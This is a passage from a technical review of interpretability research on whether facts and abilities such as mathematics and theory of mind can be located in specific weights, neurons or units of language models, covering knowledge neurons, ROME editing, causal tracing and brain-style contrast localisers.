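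Even when a single weight is indispensable, the model may have other ways of doing the same job. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one such weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of the matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight.

### Isolating mathematics

The most careful attempt to separate one ability at the level of weights concerns mathematics. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, used the same idea of subtracting one mask from another, but with a simpler score that needs no gradients. A weight's score is its size multiplied by the size of the activation it acts on:

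*Sᵢⱼ* = |*Wᵢⱼ*| × ‖*Xⱼ*‖

where ‖*Xⱼ*‖ combines that activation's values over all the tokens of an input. A small weight can therefore rank high if its input is usually large. Christ and colleagues added up the scores over 500 problems from GSM8K and kept the top few per cent of weights in each layer. They did the same for a task with little mathematics in it, either reading comprehension (RACE) or the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. Then they removed the overlap and set the remaining weights to zero.

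In five models of one to eight billion parameters, researchers removed the weights that matter most for mathematics, except those that also matter for other tasks. This destroyed performance on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but reading comprehension and general knowledge fell only about as much as they did after removing the same number of random weights. When the researchers didn't make that exception, they destroyed performance on the other tasks too, so the weights that matter most for mathematics are largely the ones that matter for other tasks.

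They also tested eight tasks they had not used to select the weights. Performance collapsed on three other sets of mathematics problems but mostly held up on common sense, dialogue and ordinary text. This pattern would be expected if the effect were specific to mathematics, and Wu and colleagues have no comparable evidence for belief. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 17% without harming the other tasks. This is weaker evidence because scaling random weights sometimes helped too.

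The method has some of the same weaknesses. Christ and colleagues tried eight values for the share of top weights to select and reported the one that worked best. They found that at least 95% of the selected weights stayed the same with a new sample of problems. Part of that stability is automatic, because a weight's size does not depend on the sample.

Removing the weights might have damaged the models' ability to write out a long chain of steps. GSM8K requires a worked solution of several steps, whereas the reading comprehension and general knowledge tests required only a choice between given answers. In the example that Christ and colleagues print, the altered model's attempt at a GSM8K problem is incoherent, when one might have expected clear sentences with wrong sums. But performance also collapsed on MathQA, which is multiple choice, and this suggests that the models lost more than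 the ability to write out solutions.

Even if the weights are specific to mathematics, there are far more of them than Wu and colleagues altered for the theory of mind claim. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they make up 1.51% of the model when the comparison task is MMLU and 1.84% when it is RACE, or around 20 million weights. Wu and colleagues altered at most 0.005% of the weights they considered in the same model. The mathematical weights are also spread almost evenly over all the model's blocks, which Christ and colleagues take to mean that mathematical reasoning is distributed throughout its parameters.

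## Locating and editing facts

Researchers searched language models for facts before they searched for mathematics or theory of mind. Facts are easier targets because a single sentence can test for one. A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" has the fact in some form. Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, set the pattern for much of the later work on abilities. The experimenter scores the parts of a model, changes the ones with the highest scores, and takes a changed answer as confirmation that the search found the right place. Later work on facts has shown that a changed answer doesn't confirm this.

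### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in a sentence. To score a neuron, they set its activation to zero, raised it back to its usual value *a* in 20 steps, and added up how steeply the probability *P* of the right answer changed along the way:

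score = (*a*/20) × Σ *P*′(*ka*/20), for *k* = 1 to 20

Here *P*′ is the slope of *P* as the neuron's activation changes. Adding up the slopes gives the total change in *P*, so the score is roughly how much the probability of the right answer would drop if this neuron's activation alone were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron and 0.52 without it, the neuron scores about 0.08.

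Some neurons score highly only because of how a prompt is worded. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They first required a neuron to score highly on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this cut-off until the facts of each relation (such as "capital of") had between two and five neurons on average. The average across all facts was 4.13 of the model's 36,864 neurons. This figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of cut-off, so it doesn't measure how many neurons a fact depends on.

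Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, which would take a probability of 0.50 down to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons that Dai and colleagues chose only for being highly active had almost no effect. The drop is partly to be expected, because the score used to choose a fact's neurons already estimates the effect of silencing them.

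Their tests of specificity are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. When the researchers erased the output weights of the 20 neurons most common among place-of-birth facts, perplexity on those facts doubled, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1%. So the neurons seem at least partly specific to a kind of fact.

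Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights of the fact's neurons and added a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons the same way. The chosen neurons are clearly relevant to the fact, but editing about four of them was not enough to change it in most cases.

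### Corrupting a fact and restoring it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the experimenter records all the activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as they enter the model, which obscures the subject of the sentence. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back one clean activation, at one token and one block. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried enough information to recover the fact.

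*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probabilities for a similar prompt in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring an activation hypothetically raised the probability to 0.5, it would have recovered 54% of the loss.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state after block 15 at the subject's last token (for example, the "le" of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

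The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle blocks respond to the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream. Attention in later blocks then carries the relevant part to the end of the sentence, where the model outputs its answer. They also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well.

Tracing measures activations, but a model has to store facts in its weights. So Meng and colleagues tried to write new facts into the weights of one middle layer.

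### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, *W*, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value *Wk* is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are separate from those in attention.) To change the Space Needle's location in the model to Paris, the experimenter needs a key for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris".

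To get the key *k*\*, Meng and colleagues put 50 short random passages in front of "The Space Needle" and averaged the activations, so that the key would not depend on what came before the name. To get the value *v*\*, they searched by gradient descent for an output vector that made the model predict "Paris". The search also penalised changes in how the model continued "The Space Needle is a", since the building should still be a tower. They then replaced *W* with

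*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons is active together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The vector *Λ* points from the old value to the new one. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, so the layer now returns the Paris value for the Space Needle. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

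(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The fraction measures how much the other key resembles the Space Needle's. If it is 0.05 for the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge receives 5% of the push towards Paris, which is probably too little to change where the model places it. A similar tower in Seattle may have a larger fraction and be more at risk. The edit can also change every weight in the matrix, which has about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL.

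To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of false statements to which models initially assign low probability. In 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one almost every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on rewordings. On questions about similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of a single layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After editing knowledge neurons, the new answer was more probable only 28.7% of the time, barely above the unedited model's 22.2%.

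Edits also generalised best when made at the middle layers and the last token of the subject, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores the facts.

### Tracing doesn't show where to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether it holds for individual facts. If tracing points to block 18 for one fact and block 5 for another, editing should work better at block 18 for the first and block 5 for the second. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine layers.

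At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, but editing within that range still worked on them.

Hase and colleagues also tested erasing and strengthening facts, since knowing a fact's location might help more with these edits than with inserting a false fact. They designed another task to match tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together.

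| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Erase the fact | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the fact | ROME | 88.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% |
| Recover the fact despite noise | Retraining five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The first row exaggerates the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the result also holds on a harder measure, success on reworded prompts, where the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and adding tracing raised this only to 30.3%. It also holds for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where knowing the location should have helped most.

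Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Every block adds to the same residual stream. Suppose blocks 16 to 20 together add 5 logits in favour of "Seattle". An edit at block 6 that adds 9 logits in favour of "Paris" will outweigh this, even if the later blocks still add their 5. The old fact is then still in the weights, but the model no longer outputs it.

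The form of the edit fits this explanation. ROME adds a matrix to the original weight matrix, so subtracting the same matrix would restore the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one form can help an auditor identify which layer was edited. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that any linear transformation can be treated as a memory of keys and values. ROME can therefore write an entry into a matrix that never stored facts.

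Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing showed where information about the subject sits while a model processes a sentence, and that ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. The results are also consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, which would explain why so many layers can be edited. But if that conjecture is true, a successful edit at one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

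### Facts or word patterns?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the located parts hold facts at all. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT, using sentences in which "this" or "that" needs a singular noun and "these" or "those" a plural one. The method found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, and it identified the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun.

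Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had used only the four determiners. It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to ("scattered rioting" is grammatical), so the neuron seems to respond to which words tend to occur together rather than to the grammatical rule. Silencing the neuron rarely changed BERT's final choice. On the sentences used for the search, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in any of the four sets in Niu and colleagues' main results.

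After Niu and colleagues used the ROME editing method to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Edits succeeded on the original prompts at least 96% of the time, but much less often on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

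The failed reversals are weaker evidence than the synonym results. Meng and colleagues had already reported that GPT-2 XL stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. Such a model might still hold facts, but only in one direction at a time. The dentist example is harder to explain unless the edit was tied to the word "toothache".

Edits also often fail to carry over to facts that follow from the edited one. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits carried over to about 90% of simple rewordings but only about 50% of questions that required a further step of reasoning. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place their student years in Boston rather than Dublin.

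*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that, for many facts, different wordings of the same question led to different knowledge neurons. This happened with three methods of finding the neurons and in several models. The paper proposes keeping localisation but tying neurons to the query instead of the fact, with attention helping to select among them.

Another defence is that researchers have been looking at the wrong units, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. They report that these features influence the expression of facts more strongly than neurons do. A few features could then describe a fact that still involves many neurons, because each feature is a pattern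 across neurons. That would help researchers understand the model, but it wouldn't mean that the fact is stored in a few weights.

People now often edit models without locating anything first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change moral judgements, skips causal tracing and applies ROME to GPT-2 XL at the layer a software toolkit sets by default. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes locating and then intervening as an established procedure. It also warns that transformers can hold the same information in many components, and that finding a component doesn't explain how it works.

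Researchers disagree about whether a better understanding would improve editing. Hase and colleagues doubt that it always would. Niu and colleagues think it would if researchers studied the whole path from question to answer rather than just the feed-forward layers.

### Are abilities easier to locate than facts?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that no method can locate individual facts, but that the abilities many questions require can be located. If they are right, the failures to locate facts give little reason to doubt that arithmetic or theory of mind can be located.

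They first had GPT-4o reword 1,000 facts four times each, and checked whether three methods found the same parts of GPT-J for all five versions. Knowledge neurons overlapped by 37.3% on average, the top three layers from causal tracing by 32.7%, and circuits by 7.2%. (The paper's introduction assigns the figures to the methods differently, but none is higher than 37.3%.)

These overlaps are far above chance, although Huang and colleagues read them as failure. The first method picked about 15 neurons per question out of roughly 459,000, and two random sets of that size would almost never share even one. Two random sets of three layers out of 28 would overlap by 11% on average. It would be better to compare different facts with the same relation. If their neurons overlap nearly as much, the neurons are tied to the relation rather than to the individual fact. Dai and colleagues' figures for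 BERT suggest that they might, since two such facts shared about 30% of their neurons.

Huang and colleagues' comparison with random neurons casts more doubt on knowledge neurons. Silencing the located neurons lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of questions, but silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. Doubling the located neurons' activations raised the probability for 85.1% of questions, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. These figures don't measure the size of the changes, so the located neurons could still have had larger effects. But the number of drops alone is not evidence that a method has found a fact.

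To locate an ability, Huang and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over hundreds of questions from one dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages. In Llama-2-7B, this selected 0.14% of the neurons, about 500, for GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. When they split the dataset in half and ran the search on each half, the two selections overlapped by 96.4%. Across five datasets and three models, the overlap ranged from 84% to 98%.

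That is much higher than 37.3%, but the two numbers measure different things. An average over hundreds of questions will be more stable than a score from one question, regardless of what the neurons do. Two halves of a dataset also share its format and style. The fair test is whether the search selects the same neurons for two datasets that require the same ability. The neurons selected for GSM8K and MetaMath overlapped by 92%, though many MetaMath questions are rewordings of GSM8K questions. The overlap was only 43% for the two sentiment datasets, Emotion, which is about people's feelings, and IMDb, which contains film reviews. GSM8K overlapped with them by 40% and 42%, so the search found barely more in common between the two sentiment tasks than between sentiment and mathematics.

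Huang and colleagues also silenced the neurons selected for each dataset and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the others.

| Neurons silenced | GSM8K | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Emotion | 0 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Code25K | 0 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

Silencing random neurons in Llama-2-7B changed scores by at most a quarter of a point, so the selected neurons do matter. But they are mostly not specific to their tasks, since silencing the mathematics neurons lowered the Emotion score more than silencing the Emotion neurons did. The zeros for GSM8K are uninformative because the intact model already scored 0% there. Only the programming neurons show some selectivity, as silencing them hurt programming most and had little effect on film reviews.

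In a third test, the researchers trained only the selected neurons. After ten passes through the data, Llama-2-7B reached 25.8% on GSM8K, compared with 5.3% when they trained an equal number of random neurons. But when they set the selected neurons to zero and trained everything else, the model still reached 25.1%, so it could learn the task without them. With a looser cut-off that selected more neurons, training random neurons also raised the score to 24.3% after five passes. Training the Emotion neurons raised the GSM8K score by 24 points, about as much as training the GSM8K neurons did. The model may simply have learned to give answers in the expected form, which both tasks require.

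The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Averaging over a dataset finds a small, stable set of neurons that the model uses heavily on that dataset. Most of these neurons also serve other tasks, and there is little evidence that they make up an ability.

### From facts to abilities

The distinction between locating and editing also applies to abilities, though it affects some experiments more than others. If removing a component destroys an ability, the intact model at least depended on that component. A successful edit or round of training doesn't show that the original model depended on the parameters that were changed, because the change may have added a new way to reach the right answer and left the old one in place.

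Abilities also lack most of what ROME relies on. A fact about the Space Needle has a subject, whose last token supplies the key, and an answer that the experimenter can replace. No single sentence states how to reason about beliefs, so an experimenter has nothing to overwrite. In a false-belief story, the right answer might be "drawer" in one version and "key cabinet" in the next, and the ability is working out which one is right. An edit that made the model answer "drawer" for James would only add a false association about James.

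Researchers who study abilities therefore rely mostly on other methods. They remove components, trace how a model keeps track of a character's belief, or copy retrained weights into another model to see whether a skill transfers. Removing a component can show that a model needs it for a task, but not that it is enough on its own. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of attention heads that models need for tasks such as mathematics, but when they kept those heads and disabled most of the others, the models did poorly on the same tasks.

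## Silencing units chosen by brain-imaging contrasts

Before removing part of a model, an experimenter has to decide which part. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because the brain regions that support an ability lie in slightly different places in different people. They solve it with a functional localiser, a pair of stimulus sets that are as alike as possible except that only one requires the ability. A volunteer goes through both sets in a brain scanner, and researchers treat the regions that respond more strongly to the set requiring the ability as that person's network for it. Three recent studies gave language models stimuli of this kind and silenced the units that responded most. Their conclusions differ on whether this method finds the units that theory of mind depends on.

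### Three networks in the brain

The language network responds more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. The multiple-demand network responds more to hard versions of spatial, verbal and mathematical tasks than to easy versions, and neuroscientists link it to working memory and attention. The theory-of-mind network responds more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories. *Taking common ground into account*, a study of how people plan what to say, used this contrast and found activity on both sides of the brain near where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and in areas along the midline.

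Ten stories of each kind are usually enough for one person. Nearly all the participants in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* read that many, in two runs of 262 seconds. But some of the areas that respond are not specific to beliefs. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes an experiment in which one of them, the medial prefrontal cortex, responded as much to stories about a person's appearance as to stories about their thoughts.

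### From brain regions to units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, carried the method over to models. They recorded every unit at the output of every block and compared each unit's activations on the two sets with Welch's t-test:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is the unit's average activation on a set, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of stimuli. A unit scores highly if the gap between its two averages is large compared with the variation within each set. The researchers then set the highest-scoring 1% of units to zero and tested the model.

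The score depends heavily on the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both. With ten stories in each set, *t* is 1.7, and with a hundred it is 5.3. With ten stories in each set, about 1% of the units that don't distinguish the two kinds of story will score above 2.55 by luck, and so rank ahead of the unit in the example. The procedure always returns 1% of the units, even for a model in which no unit distinguishes beliefs from photographs.

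Setting a unit to zero is a blunt intervention because the unit's value is a running total across blocks. Zeroing a unit at block 20 erases everything the first 20 blocks added to it, although later blocks can add to it again.

### Language units

For language, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' responses to 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They found units that responded more strongly to the sentences in all 18 models they examined, and silenced them in ten. Silencing only 0.125% of a model's units lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 73.3 to 61.0, while silencing as many random units left it at 73.1. In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is just 46 units, and without them the model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fell from 81% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, lost less than two points on average.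 With 1% of the units silenced, every model did much worse, and Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool".

These units are clearly necessary for language, but they are not separate from the rest of the model's abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without them cannot do any task presented in words, so it shows no sign of the split between language and thought seen in global aphasia. Strings of made-up words are also unlike most training text, so the contrast may select units that are needed to process any ordinary text.

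A narrower contrast gives better evidence that the method can work. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, it used half of 1,000 sentence pairs to select units and the other half for testing. Silencing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average across seven models, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The average loss ranged from 0.8 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma.

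### Reasoning and theory of mind in some models

To find multiple-demand units, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. They then tested ten models on multiple-choice mathematics questions with five levels of difficulty. If the units serve demanding thought, silencing them should reduce accuracy most on the hardest questions. The researchers report this pattern in three models, but their detailed results don't support it well. In one of the three, Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than 5 on the hardest. In the other two, the loss did not grow steadily with difficulty. The test may not be able to show such a pattern anyway, because the models are closer to guessing on hard questions and their accuracy has less room to fall.

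For theory of mind, they used the ten belief stories and ten photograph stories from the brain studies. They tested the models on ToMi, a set of short stories in the style of the Sally–Anne test. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions each model answered correctly.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Intact | Belief-selected units silenced | Random units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
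| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues count the first four models as having specialised units. Silencing the belief-selected units in these models lowered false-belief accuracy by 14 to 16 points, compared with 4 to 10 for random units. When 2% of the units were silenced instead of 1%, the gap between belief-selected and random units was at least 10 points in all four. Accuracy on true-belief questions changed by less than 4 points. This could mean that the units are specific to false beliefs, or that the models became more likely to name the object's real location, whatever the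 character believed. Phi-3.5-mini certainly changed in this second way, since silencing either set of units lowered its false-belief score by 33 points and raised its true-belief score by more than 10.

The main problem is that the researchers picked these four models after seeing the results. Across all ten models, silencing belief-selected units lowered scores by an average of 2.9 points more than silencing random ones, but the difference has a standard deviation of 12.5 points between models, so the average could easily be due to chance. Much of the variation comes from Qwen2.5-3B, where silencing random units lowered the score by 30 points more than silencing the selected ones.

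Silencing random units may sometimes do so much damage because a few coordinates carry the enormous activations that maintain attention sinks. Each coordinate appears once in every block, so a random 1% of the units in a 32-block model has a better than one-in-four chance of including any given coordinate in at least one block. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over only three random selections, so a single selection that included one of these coordinates could shift the average a lot.

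### A larger test finds no difference

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They used the same stimuli, but now with three tests of false belief (ToMi, the longer stories of OpenToM, and the conversations of FANToM) and three of mathematical and visual reasoning. They compared the top 1% of units with 15 random selections and with the bottom 1%, those with the lowest *t*.

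Silencing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six tests. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, silencing the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than silencing the top ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that silencing the units selected with arithmetic lowered accuracy on the three belief tests more than silencing the units selected with belief stories.

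The bottom units are a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, but by their formula a unit with a *t* of −6 responds very differently to the two kinds of story, with a lower value on the belief stories. Later blocks can use a low value as easily as a high one, so the bottom units may carry as much information about beliefs as the top ones. This objection doesn't apply to the randomly selected units, and silencing the top units also hurt performance no more than silencing those.

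The arithmetic result could mean that both kinds of task depend on the same general-purpose units. But the arithmetic localiser has a hundred sums in each set instead of ten stories, so its selection is less noisy and more likely to find units that matter for some task. Jamaa and colleagues don't report perplexity or the reverse test, silencing belief-selected units during mathematics, so it's also possible that the silencing damaged the model generally.

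### More stories and a small effect

To address the shortage of stories, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 1,400 new stimuli modelled on material from brain studies. There were 100 for each of 14 conditions, grouped into four suites. LatentBeliefs contrasts false beliefs and unfulfilled desires with photographs, plain descriptions and mechanical causes. CommunicativeIntent contrasts lies and irony with literal or meaningless remarks. GameBeliefs pairs two questions about the same money game, one about what a player believes and one about how much money the player ends up with. MoralIntent contrasts knowingly harming someone with having an accident.

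They built eight localisers from these suites. Five simply compare all the target stimuli with all the controls. The other three are stricter, scoring a unit by its weakest difference across all pairings of a target condition with a control condition. A unit that distinguishes false beliefs from descriptions but not from photographs therefore scores poorly. The researchers kept units with a significant difference in either direction, up to 1% of the model, and silenced them in 20 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. As a control, they silenced the same number of units with *t* closest to zero.

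Averaged over all models and localisers, silencing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind tests by 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This loss was 0.06 larger (0.02 to 0.11) than the loss from silencing the control units, which lowered performance about three-quarters as much. If these figures are in log-odds, as is usual in this kind of regression, a difference of 0.06 is a little over one percentage point for a model that gets 70% of the questions right.

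Silencing the same units also impaired pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. Pragmatics scores fell by 0.07 more than under the control (interval 0.02 to 0.12). Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that models use shared machinery for social reasoning and for interpreting what people say. Scores on tests of grammar and logical inference did not fall credibly, but the estimated fall was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, and the researchers could not establish that pragmatics scores fell more than scores on these general language tests.

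In 13 of the models they also tested entity tracking, here remembering what was in each of several boxes. Silencing the selected units affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics, and with most of the localisers performance fell most on entity tracking. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. The units may therefore help a model track where objects are, which a story about a moved object requires whether or not a character has a false belief about it.

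The average also hides large differences between localisers. The next table shows how much more damage silencing the selected units caused than silencing the control units. Negative numbers mean that silencing the control units caused more damage.

| Localiser | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.14 | 0.15 |
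| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| All four suites | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| CommunicativeIntent | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| MoralIntent | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| CommunicativeIntent, strict | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Only the first three did credibly more damage than their controls, and the third barely did. The average for the seven localisers other than GameBeliefs is close to zero for both kinds of task. GameBeliefs is also the only localiser for which silencing the units credibly lowered scores on the general language tests, so its large effect may be partly due to general damage.

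The GameBeliefs contrast also has its own weakness, because its two conditions use the same story but different questions. The shared story rules out differences in plot and vocabulary. In one example, though, the model has to complete "Ben evidently believes that" with a clause about cheating or a computer glitch, and "Ben will now have" with a sum of money. The researchers read the activations at the last token before the answer, where a unit might respond to the kind of phrase that comes next.

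LatentBeliefs provides the better evidence for theory of mind. Its simple version did more damage than its control and did not credibly harm performance on the general language tests. CommunicativeIntent is the closest in content to pragmatics but had no such effect on it, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers tested. Jamaa and colleagues tested only four of the ten models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' belief experiment, and only one of those four, Llama-3.1-8B, had shown the effect. They did not test Mistral-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B or Llama-2-13B.

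The new sample could also have missed an effect as small as the one Tsvilodub and colleagues found. With 11 models, the t-test Jamaa and colleagues used could detect a difference of 1.3 points only if that difference varied by less than about 2 points from model to model. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' data, it varied by 12.5 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues could detect much smaller effects because they combined 20 models, eight localisers and about 20 datasets per model. Their result and Jamaa and colleagues' null result can therefore both be right.

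More stories should give a cleaner selection. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked how reliable the selection was by choosing units with 90% of the stimuli and testing them on the remaining 10%, ten times over. For the simple localisers, the units still responded differently to the two kinds of stimuli in at least eight of the ten rounds. But having more stories can't be the whole explanation, because MoralIntent was one of the most reliable localisers in this check, yet silencing its units had no more effect than silencing the controls.

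The controls differ too. Random units sometimes include coordinates that every task depends on, which makes a localiser look worse than it is. Choosing units with *t* near zero excludes strong responders to the opposite condition, but these units may lie in different blocks from the selected units or have smaller activations. Silencing them would then do less harm, which would make the localiser look better than it is. None of the three studies describes matching its controls to the selected units in depth and activation size, so a difference of 0.06 is hard to interpret.

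Differences in scoring could explain some of the rest. AlKhamissi and colleagues took whichever answer the model found more probable, so even a badly damaged model gave an answer and would get about half of the two-choice questions right by guessing. Tsvilodub and colleagues did much the same. Jamaa and colleagues required the model to generate the letter of the right option, so a model that could no longer follow this format would fail even if it still favoured the right answer. Such failures would lower scores for reasons unrelated to beliefs, possibly after silencing control units as well as selected ones. Scoring the same damaged models both ways would show how much this matters.

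All three studies silenced units at the outputs of blocks, so granularity doesn't explain why they disagree, but it may explain why the effects are weak. An attention head can spread its contribution over thousands of coordinates, so zeroing 1% of the units removes a little of many heads' output but rarely all of any one head's. Jamaa and colleagues suggest looking inside the blocks instead.

### Responding without being needed

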